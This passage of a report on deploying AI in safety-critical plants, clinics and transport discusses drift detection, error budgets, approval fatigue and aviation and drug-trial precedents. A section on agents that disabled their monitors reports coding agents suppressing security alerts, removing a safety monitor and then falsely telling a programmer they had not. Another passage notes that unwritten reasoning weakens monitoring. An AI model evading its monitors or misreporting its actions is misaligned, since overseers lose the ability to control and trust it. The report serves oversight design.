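| Changes in inputs | More questions concern machines installed this year | The evidence from the trial no longer matches the work |

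A fall in the override rate can matter as much as a rise. If the reviewer goes from overriding 5% of answers to 1%, either the adviser has improved or the reviewer has stopped reading. Planted errors can show which, because a reviewer who is still reading will keep catching them.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to give the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise an engineer who finds that a valve setting changed at 3 a.m. may not be able to tell whether the AI or the night shift did it. The agencies also want vendors to tell customers when they discover that an AI product can give improper advice. This would help a small operator a good deal, since the vendor hears about failures from all its customers.

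Near misses reach the log only if people report them. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding workers for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. A bonus for a month without AI errors would probably do the same. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described surgical students so afraid of an AI training system recording their mistakes that they performed unnaturally. If the factory's log records who made each override, and managers use it to judge staff, reviewers may start approving answers they would otherwise question.

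### Drift and thresholds

Drift is a decline in accuracy as the work moves away from the data or cases used to train and test the model. It can occur even when the vendor has frozen a language model, because the questions, the documents the model searches and the equipment it describes still change.

To detect drift, an operator compares a count with what it would expect if nothing had changed. The factory's adviser gives 500 pieces of advice a quarter, and 1 in 500 is dangerously wrong, so a reviewer who catches nearly all the dangerous errors should find about one a quarter. The table shows how well different thresholds would work if the true rate tripled.

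| Act when the reviewer finds | Chance of a false alarm in a quarter | Chance of detecting the tripled rate in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 80% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 58% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 35% |

All of these thresholds have drawbacks. With a threshold of four, the factory would have a false alarm only about once in 13 years, but it would take more than eight months on average to notice that its adviser had become three times as dangerous. A threshold of two would detect the change much sooner but raise a false alarm about once a year. The factory could use both, with a less disruptive response to the lower one. For example, an engineer might reread that month's advice after two dangerous answers in a quarter, and the factory might suspend the adviser after four.

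More common events reveal a change sooner. If the reviewer normally overrides 5% of the advice, the factory expects 25 overrides a quarter and will rarely see 40 by chance. If the rate doubles, the count will reach 40 in more than nine quarters out of ten. But most overrides concern small matters, such as a missing part number, so the override rate could stay flat even if dangerous errors tripled. Changes in the inputs can give the earliest warning because nobody has to judge an answer to spot them. When questions about a new type of press rise from 2% to 15% of the total, the factory can test the adviser on that press before any advice about it goes wrong.

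Operators can also use software to detect bad outputs, but they should first estimate how many alarms will be false. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the factory's dangerous answers and 5% of the rest. In a year it would flag three or four of the four dangerous answers and about 100 harmless ones, or roughly 28 false alarms for every real one. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

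A threshold does little good if people have to hold a meeting before acting on it. Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's models write and run software, has a threshold that takes effect automatically. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a separate AI classifier checks each action in auto mode and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

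### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for running its online services, has a well-known method for turning failures into action. Engineers first agree how often a service must work. If the target is 99.9% over 30 days, the permitted failure is

(1 − 0.999) × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes

This allowance is the error budget. Developers may release new features while some of it remains. A release that takes the service down for 30 minutes leaves about 13 minutes for the rest of the period. Once the budget is gone, the team halts new releases, apart from urgent fixes, until the service is back within its target. Engineers also watch how fast they are using the budget. If 1% of requests are failing, ten times the permitted share, a 30-day budget will last three days.

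Developers want to release new features, and the engineers on call want nothing to break. The error budget settles this conflict in advance by setting a limit that both groups accepted when nobody was under pressure. It also discourages wasted work on extra reliability, since users seldom notice the difference between 99.99% and 100%.

Operators of safety-critical systems could also agree in advance what happens when the budget is used up, but the rest of the method suits them poorly. Forty-three minutes of failure is acceptable for an email service because each minute does little harm and users can try again later, whereas a single 43-minute failure of a ventilator alarm could kill a patient. People are also tempted to use all of a budget, while ALARP requires operators to keep reducing even a tolerable risk where practicable. Halting new releases works for a website, where a recent change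 often causes the trouble, but it leaves the current version running, so an adviser that had begun to give dangerous advice would continue to do so.

An operator could instead set a budget for errors that someone catches before they do harm, but allow no harm. The factory expects its reviewer to catch about four dangerous answers a year, so it might set the budget at five. On the sixth, it would stop adding sites and return the adviser to shadow mode. If an injury occurred or dangerous advice reached a mechanic, it would suspend the adviser at once, however much budget was left. Even if the adviser's error rate stayed the same, it would exceed the budget by chance in about one year in five. The factory might find these false alarms annoying, but each would only slow repairs for some weeks.

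The weakness of this scheme is that a diligent reviewer uses up the budget faster. A reviewer who knows that one more report will halt the project has a reason to call the next error minor, so someone outside the project should classify the errors.

### Agents that switched off their monitors

An AI agent that can change software may also be able to change the software that monitors it. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two such cases from internal coding work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts on 3 October because it interpreted an instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, as covering safety notifications too. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then incorrectly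 told a programmer that it had not. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI said that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. It does not yet have a satisfying explanation and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring. For an operator, the reason for the behavior may matter less than what the agent can access. A maintenance agent that can only file work orders cannot edit its monitor, even if it tends to avoid monitoring. The cases are a much more direct warning to an operator whose agents write or install software.

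A monitor can miss things even when it stays on. Developers often check an agent by reading its outputs and written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, fears that these checks will become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team is developing monitors that examine a model's internal activity instead. Anthropic already runs some in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

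Monitoring should never be an operator's only cap on harm, because an agent may be able to switch its monitor off. If the monitor would normally detect a fault within half an hour, an agent that disables it can keep doing damage until a person happens to notice. A hard limit on the number of actions would still hold, provided the agent cannot change that limit. The operator can also set the harness to stop the agent whenever the monitor stops responding, but this would not help if the monitor were running and failed to detect a fault.

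### What automation leaves to people

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators in an automated control room mostly have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

People are poor at monitoring automatic systems. Experiments have shown that even a well-motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. People also get worse at taking over because their skills fade without practice, and they tend to have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the person cannot check the decisions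 as they are made and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Some recent evidence fits this account. Banks told the National Academies workshop about a call centre that automated its easy calls. The workers were left with only difficult calls and no easy ones as a rest, and their stress and anxiety rose. At the same workshop, David Bates of Harvard University was concerned that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. If he is right, a more accurate model could lead reviewers to miss a larger share of its errors. An operator who multiplies the new model's error rate by the reviewers' old miss rate would then underestimate the risk.

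The controllers Bainbridge described in 1983 displayed a number, whereas a language model gives an answer with fluent reasons for it. Those reasons may help a reviewer find a mistake, or they may persuade the reviewer that there isn't one.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it. People reviewing a good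 language model's output would see wrong advice much less often than 12 times in 40, so they would have less reason to be suspicious.

Approval fatigue occurs when a reviewer who has approved a long run of harmless requests begins to approve them without reading. Most of the published figures come from coding agents, which ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests. That figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since most of the commands are safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for a whole piece of work.

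Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

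The published totals also show how far the testers and the classifier overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through from 116 to 110. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have refused about 16 if the two checks had failed independently. The numbers are small, but people and software seem to find some of the same commands hard to judge, so a second check may add less than you would expect from its own success rate.

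The experiment probably makes human review look worse than it would be in a plant, because the testers had no stake in the code and approving the command could not hurt anybody. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. The result should still worry the factory, which guessed that its engineer would miss 1 dangerous answer in 50. If the engineer missed as many as the testers did, the expected deaths would rise from one every 1,250 years to one every 29. The engineer's task is easier in one respect, since 2,000 pieces of advice a year is only about eight each working day.

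Anthropic concluded that software should do most of the approving, and Claude Code now works this way by default. The evidence supports this for a long series of small, mostly reversible commands. However, the software check still let through 11% of the commands that the researchers had chosen as clearly dangerous, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That recommendation makes sense only if the human review differs from the one in the experiment.

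### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. This software does only that one job, but doctors may come to depend on general-purpose AI in the same way.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres where 19 experienced endoscopists had begun to use AI software in some colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

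The study was not randomised, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The doctors may also have been busier. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382 (comment to Science Media Centre UK, republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

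Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the software, with it, and after its removal. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
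|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced group while they used it. Their unadjusted rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but the three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists. The group had not lost skill, but they had not learned much from the software either.

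The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. The Norwegian confidence interval for the experienced group is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors may also have stayed alert because they had agreed to a trial that would record their performance after the software was removed, whereas the Polish researchers looked back at ordinary work. It is reasonable to treat loss of skill as possible but unproven after a few months of use, and neither study can show what happens after five years. An operator can measure loss of skill directly by having staff do some of the work without the AI and comparing the results with those from before the AI was introduced.

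The Norwegian result for less experienced doctors may be more relevant to a plant. People who start their careers with an AI tool may perform well while they have it, and a manager who sees only those results could easily assume they would do equally well without it.

### What makes review effective

A reviewer needs enough time to check each request properly. If an agent files 40 work orders an hour, one engineer has 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the company needs more than three engineers doing nothing else, or it must limit the agent to 12 orders an hour for each engineer. Operators should do this calculation before they describe human approval as a safeguard.

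The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the model. JPL's drivers could improve Claude's route because they had ground images that Claude had not seen. A reviewer who reads only the model's answer and its summary of the evidence can check whether the two agree, but not whether either is true. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to test AI outputs against other sources, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For a sample of cases, the factory could have its engineer write down a diagnosis before seeing the adviser's. This takes longer, but it makes automation bias much less likely because the engineer has already formed an opinion.

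Reviewers do better with few cases, as long as those cases are worth reading. People rejected 39% of Claude's plans and 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than danger, so the figures do not measure safety, but they do show that users had opinions about the plans. A company could let software approve cheap, reversible orders and have its engineers review those that are irreversible or take safety equipment out of service. However, Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to rare events, and if one plan in 500 is dangerous, a reviewer who reads eight plans a day will find nothing wrong for months at a time. The company could give reviewers something to find by planting an error every week or two and telling them afterwards whether they caught it.

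Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse. If approval takes one click, and refusal means a written explanation and a delayed shift, people will approve doubtful cases. Refusal is easier when the job can be done another way, such as by the procedure the plant used before. The reviewer must also be able to act in time. At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, cited a self-driving car crash that the people overseeing the car could not intervene to prevent. The FAA's assurance that people keep every decision about air traffic depends on the same conditions.

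### Stopping an agent in mid-task

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models as potential insider threats and assume from the start that a model is compromised. According to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*, he wants an "authorized person" to be able to halt a model at any moment, even halfway through a job. He compared this to an emergency brake. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that the brake would not depend on the model recognising its own mistake, and that such controls should sit outside the model.

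Being able to stop an agent at any time is a sensible minimum, but it is harder to do safely in a plant. Suppose an agent is switching a cooling system from pump A to pump B. If it turns A off before it turns B on, and somebody stops it between the two steps, the equipment has no cooling. An agent that starts B first leaves at least one pump running whenever it is stopped. Engineers therefore have to arrange each task so that every intermediate state is safe, or provide a simple controller that can finish the task. They can test this in a simulator by stopping the agent after every step.

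The operator also has to decide who may stop the agent. Nadella's "authorized person" could be a senior manager who is asleep when the fault appears. Suppose a technician needs 20 minutes to notice that an agent is filing bad work orders, ten minutes to reach a manager, and one minute to cut the agent off. At 40 orders an hour, the agent files about 20 in that time. If the technician may stop it without asking, it files 14. Noticing the fault still takes most of the time, but the ten-minute delay is easy to remove. It would make sense to let anyone on shift stop the agent, since a needless stop loses the company some hours of work. It would also make sense to require whoever accepted the risk to approve a restart, because an unwise one could repeat the accident.

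Withdrawal can be partial or temporary. The operator can take away one permission, restore full review or put the agent back in shadow mode while engineers find the fault. These smaller steps are useful because people will take them sooner. If staff can only choose between full use and none, they may put up with a growing problem for weeks before shutting the system down.

### Going back to manual work

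An operator can safely withdraw an AI system only if it has enough people with the skill to do the work without it. Suppose a maintenance department had five planners who each wrote 20 plans a week by hand. With an AI tool, three planners can write the same 100 plans, so the company does not replace two who retire. If the tool then fails, the three can write only 60 plans a week, and 40 go unwritten. After a month the backlog is about 160, including some plans for safety equipment.

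The company could keep the extra planners, arrange to borrow some, or decide in advance which 60 plans matter most. All of these cost money, which the company should include when it calculates the AI's benefit. Borrowing is the least dependable option, because neighbouring companies that use the same model may need their own planners in the same week.

Practice helps operators maintain their skill. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator where that would be unsafe. Operators cannot rehearse unforeseen faults on a simulator, so Bainbridge thought they should practise general strategies as well as fixed responses. A maintenance department could switch off its AI tool for one unannounced day a month and record how many plans the staff complete and how many errors they make. The test would also show whether the old forms,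 passwords and paper drawings still exist.

If staff cannot keep up on those days, the company should not count withdrawing the AI as a safeguard. It would do better to give the AI only as much work as staff could take back.

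## How aviation, medicine and road transport admitted new technology

A plant that withdraws its AI has to keep running until people take over the work. Similarly, an airliner that loses an engine over the ocean has to stay in the air until it reaches an airport. Regulators spent decades deciding how far from an airport a twin-engine airliner may fly, and they raised the limit in steps, each conditional on evidence from the one before. The authorities that approve new drugs and driverless cars also work in steps, but they require quite different evidence.

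### Twin-engine airliners

In 1953 American regulators ruled that an airliner with two or three engines must stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at its speed with one engine stopped. Piston engines then failed about once every 4,000 hours, according to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, a legal history of the rule (DeSantis, 2013). Jets proved far more reliable, and regulators exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964. By the 1980s Boeing and Airbus were selling twin-engine jets that could cross the Atlantic, but the rule forced these jets onto longer routes than their competitors. J. Lynn Helms, who ran the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said in 1980 that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine jets fly long routes over water.

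The FAA (2007) describes "increasing pressure from the airline industry" to let twin-engine airplanes fly farther from airports. In 1977 it had allowed Caribbean flights up to 75 minutes from an airport. TWA flew the first extended-range service across the Atlantic, from Boston to Paris, on 1 February 1985. The airplane stayed within 75 minutes of a suitable airport, and eleven FAA representatives on board watched the engine readings. The more direct route saved 76 nautical miles. That June the FAA published guidance for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it raised the limit to 180. The industry calls these flights ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

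The longer limits came with stricter standards for how often engines shut down in flight. Suppose that each engine shuts down *r* times an hour, that the two fail independently, and that reaching an airport takes *T* hours. Then

double failures per flight hour = 2 × *r*² × *T*

Either engine can fail first, so the rate of first failures is 2*r*. The probability that the other engine then fails within *T* hours is about *r* × *T*. For the piston engines of 1952 and a one-hour limit, the formula gives one double failure in 8 million flight hours, the same figure that DeSantis reports. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would have had one every 16 years.

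The first shutdown rate in the table is the one piston engines achieved, and the others are the highest rates the FAA came to accept for each limit.

| Limit | Allowed from | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Calculated double failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1953 | 0.25 | 1 in 8 million flight hours |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 1 in 420 million |
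| 330 minutes | 2011 | 0.01 | 1 in 910 million |

The FAA let airlines fly further only as the engines improved by more than enough to offset the added risk. The limit became more than five times as long, while the calculated risk fell by a factor of more than 100. By contrast, an operator who gives an AI agent more authority usually accepts more risk in exchange for more benefit.

Nobody could have measured the rates in the last column, because showing that an accident is very rare takes an impractical amount of failure-free testing. The FAA counted single shutdowns instead. A new combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours in service across all airlines. An engine that just met the 180-minute standard would shut down about five times in those hours. With so few shutdowns, the true rate could easily be twice as high as the observed rate, but engineers would have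 five failures to investigate. For each combination, the FAA listed the necessary repairs and changes in a document that airlines had to follow.

The FAA set the standard of 0.02 after disappointing results. According to its *Airbus A330-243*, a study of a later accident, the agency had expected engines to become more reliable in the first few years of extended flights, but they did not. It then required engines to match the record of a widely used engine with the lowest shutdown rate before they could be used for flights 180 minutes from an airport. Manufacturers and airlines wanted the longer routes, so they had a strong reason to find out why engines stopped. Shutdown rates have since fallen to a tenth or less of their earlier level on some engines.

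### The airline's own approval

The FAA approved the aircraft and the airline separately, so a good engine was not enough. Releasing an AI model and using it in a particular plant are likewise separate decisions. An airline needed 12 months' experience with the aircraft before it could fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at that limit before it could fly up to 180 minutes away. The FAA could shorten these periods, but it always required at least one demonstration flight.

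The airline also had to show that it could keep its engines running and cope if one stopped. It had to choose diversion airports with acceptable weather and rescue services, check them during the flight, and carry enough fuel to reach one in the worst plausible case. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) lists 14 parts of the maintenance programme, including a special check before each flight, monitoring of oil consumption, and limits on "dual maintenance", which are meant to stop a mechanic from making the same mistake on both engines during one visit. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) sums up the approach as "preclude and protect", meaning that airlines should prevent diversions and make safe any that still happen.

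A flight in March 2003 severely tested the second half. The crew of a United Airlines Boeing 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific, about three hours from the nearest airport. DeSantis recounts that they flew 177 minutes on the other engine and landed safely in Hawaii.

The Boeing 777 had reached the 180-minute limit through a shorter process. Boeing wanted it to have 180-minute approval on the day airlines received it, before it had any service record. The FAA agreed to a process called early ETOPS, in which the manufacturer had to show that it had removed the design flaws that had caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft, and then pass demanding ground and flight tests. European regulators were less convinced and held the 777 to 120 minutes for its first year, but they later became more willing to grant early approval. Airbus' *EASA certifies A350 XWB for up to 370 minutes ETOPS* (2014)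 announced European approval for the A350 before any airline had flown it.

Early ETOPS is a weak precedent for skipping the early stages of AI deployment. The FAA accepted tests in place of service experience because engineers knew why previous engines had failed and could inspect the new one for the same faults. Engineers have no comparable record of why language models fail, and they cannot inspect a model to confirm that a fault is gone.

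### What forced aviation to retreat

The formula for double failures assumes that the engines fail independently. On 24 August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 flying from Toronto to Lisbon lost both engines over the Atlantic from a single cause. Mechanics who were behind schedule had fitted a replacement engine with mismatched fuel and hydraulic tubes, which rubbed together until the fuel tube cracked. The crew noticed that one wing held less fuel than the other and opened a valve that fed the leaking engine from the fuller wing. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided the last 65 nautical miles to an airfield in the Azores. Eighteen people were injured in the evacuation, but nobody died.

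On the same day, Air Transat announced that its three A330s would stay within 60 minutes of an airport instead of 120. According to the FAA's study, the airline had authority for 150 minutes, though this route needed only 120. FlightGlobal reported that Canada's government fined the airline C$250,000 and kept the lower limit until crews had completed refresher training. The FAA's 2007 rule then required a warning when fuel falls below what the flight needs, but exempted existing twin-engine designs that stayed within 180 minutes of an airport.

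In 2018 an engine fault led the FAA to restrict extended flights more widely. Rolls-Royce found that some compressor blades in its Trent 1000 engine vibrated and weakened at high thrust. If one engine on a Boeing 787 stopped, the pilots would run the other at high thrust for hours, which could make it fail too. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) took effect at once, without prior consultation, and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. It cut the affected aircraft's maximum flying time to a diversion airport from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018), and banned extended flights altogether with some versions of the engine. The FAA estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft, for an hour's work on the manual, but airlines that had to fly longer routes presumably paid more.

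When an airline's engine shutdown rate is too high, the FAA requires an investigation before it withdraws the airline's approval, because a small airline can exceed the limit after a single shutdown. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft might accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so one shutdown would give it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01 for the longest flights. An airline with a hundred such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit. The FAA reduces or revokes the approval if it finds a common cause or a systemic problem that the airline has not fixed. A hospital or factory with one AI system has the same problem as the small airline, since one bad week can look like a trend.

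Extended flights have had a very good safety record. They grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, and DeSantis concluded in 2013 that none had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. That wording excludes some serious accidents, such as the loss of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic in 2009, which killed 228 people after a sensor failure and pilot error. It also leaves open whether another choice would have been safer. Sprogis (1990), in *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview*, asked why manufacturers had not put the new, more reliable engines on three- and four-engine aircraft. The reason was mostly cost, and passengers got cheaper and more direct flights in return. Sprogis's question resembles Dobbe's objection that people compare a general-purpose model with doing nothing instead of with the best alternative.

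### Drug trials and their stopping rules

Drug companies want early approval, and so do many patients, especially those who are dying and have no other treatment. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a drug, and ethics committees must approve the trials beforehand. In phase 1, researchers typically give the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients and look for signs of benefit and for side effects. In phase 3, they usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. Monitoring continues after approval, because even a trial of 3,000 patients will often miss a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

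By the FDA's estimates, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1 of clinical trials, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remainder pass phase 3, so only 6 or 7 in 100 pass all three. If an operator's AI projects always advance to the next stage, its stages may not be testing anything.

The time between first uses matters as well as the number of people exposed. In London in 2006, researchers gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers at intervals of a few minutes. All six became critically ill. If the researchers had waited a day after the first dose, they would probably have harmed only one person. European guidance now recommends such a wait. Operators who introduce an AI system at several sites on the same morning similarly lose the chance to discover a problem at one site before it affects the others.

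Large trials also have rules for stopping early. A committee independent of the company reviews the results at set times, while patients and their doctors still do not know who is receiving the drug. Statisticians must set the thresholds for stopping in advance, because each extra look at the results raises the risk of a false finding. If the drug has no effect and the committee stops whenever a result passes the usual 5% test, five looks raise that risk to about 14%. Committees therefore require much stronger evidence to stop early for benefit, and often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm.

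The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that drugs can improve the measure doctors are watching and still kill patients. Doctors were already prescribing encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predicted sudden death. The trial compared the drugs with a placebo, and its organisers stopped this comparison in 1989 because more patients were dying on the drugs. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 who took the placebo. An AI tool could similarly improve a number that managers watch, such as the speed of repairs, while making the plant more dangerous.

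### Approving changes in advance

A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but software companies want to keep improving their products. Makers of medical software normally need new permission from the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. For devices that use AI, the FDA asks that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

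Suppose a company sells software that flags strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let it release a version retrained on images from a new scanner, provided that this version still catches 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the company wants the software to look for tumours too, it needs a new authorisation.

An operator of general-purpose AI could copy the protocol by deciding, before any update arrives, which tests a new model must pass and who will grade the results. It would have trouble describing the changes in advance. The maker of the stroke software chooses what to change, but a hospital that buys access to a language model learns of a change when the vendor announces it, and may never learn what the vendor did.

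### An AI consultation aid in Nairobi

The best evidence about a general-purpose model in ordinary medical care comes from Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Their tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes and decisions during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, which the clinician can ignore. iAfrica reports that the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, adapted to Kenyan guidelines.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a group from Penda, the Nairobi county government and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics to clinicians with and without AI Consult, an AI-based clinical support tool. They randomly assigned the tool to clinicians, and independent physicians then rated the quality of care on a five-point scale, according to UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors per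 visit than those without it.

*AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025) reports that an ethics committee and Kenya's health ministry approved the Penda study. This gave Penda outside scrutiny that few AI operators seek. The comparison group was equally valuable because it let Penda measure whether clinicians made fewer mistakes overall, not just how often they changed their minds after a red signal.

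The result needs some caution. OpenAI supplied the model, helped to pay for the study and employed several of the researchers. Visits to the same clinician tend to be similar, so the 39,849 visits provide less information than the same number of independent visits would. Errors in the notes are also an indirect measure of patients' health, as irregular heartbeats were in the arrhythmia trial. iAfrica also reports that two patients died during the study, and that acting on the tool's alerts might have prevented both deaths. If that is right, the deaths are evidence that the tool could recognise dangerous cases and not that it caused harm.

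The study supports using a language model as an extra check on a clinician who still makes every decision. It provides little evidence about replacing the clinician with a model, and many later models have surpassed the one it tested. Penda would have good reason to expect a newer model to do better, but the trial does not show that it would.

### Who agreed to Utah's pilot

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals goes further, because Doctronic's system is eventually supposed to act before a doctor reviews its decision. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase when the state published results in May 2026, so the doctors' 91% agreement with the system's renewals was measured only under full review.

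In an unusual legal arrangement, the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute. This gives the state a simple way to make the company pull back, since Doctronic loses its legal protection if it breaks the contract. But a system could keep to every term and still give worse care than expected.

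The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made the decision. The state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the office about the AI prescribing pilot in April, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians and other clinicians in charge of licensing said they had been blindsided. Air traffic controllers made much the same complaint about SMART. In both cases, officials could easily have asked the people with the most practical knowledge before the launch.

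The following month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to the health record kept by a patient's usual doctor. Such a record might include a recent kidney test showing that a drug is unsafe for the patient. The memorandum weighs this advantage against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is a fair way to judge whether the AI is worse than current practice, but a poor reason to leave the safeguard out. Even if many doctors manage without the record, ALARP would require comparing the cost of access with the harm it prevents.

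### Waymo and Cruise

Driverless taxi companies have to persuade the authorities in each place where they operate. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses paid rides. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, although city officials, who had no veto, had objected that the cars were obstructing fire crews.

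Cruise lost its permits within three months. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. It then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, as it was designed to do after one, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible safety response, but here it did much of the harm.

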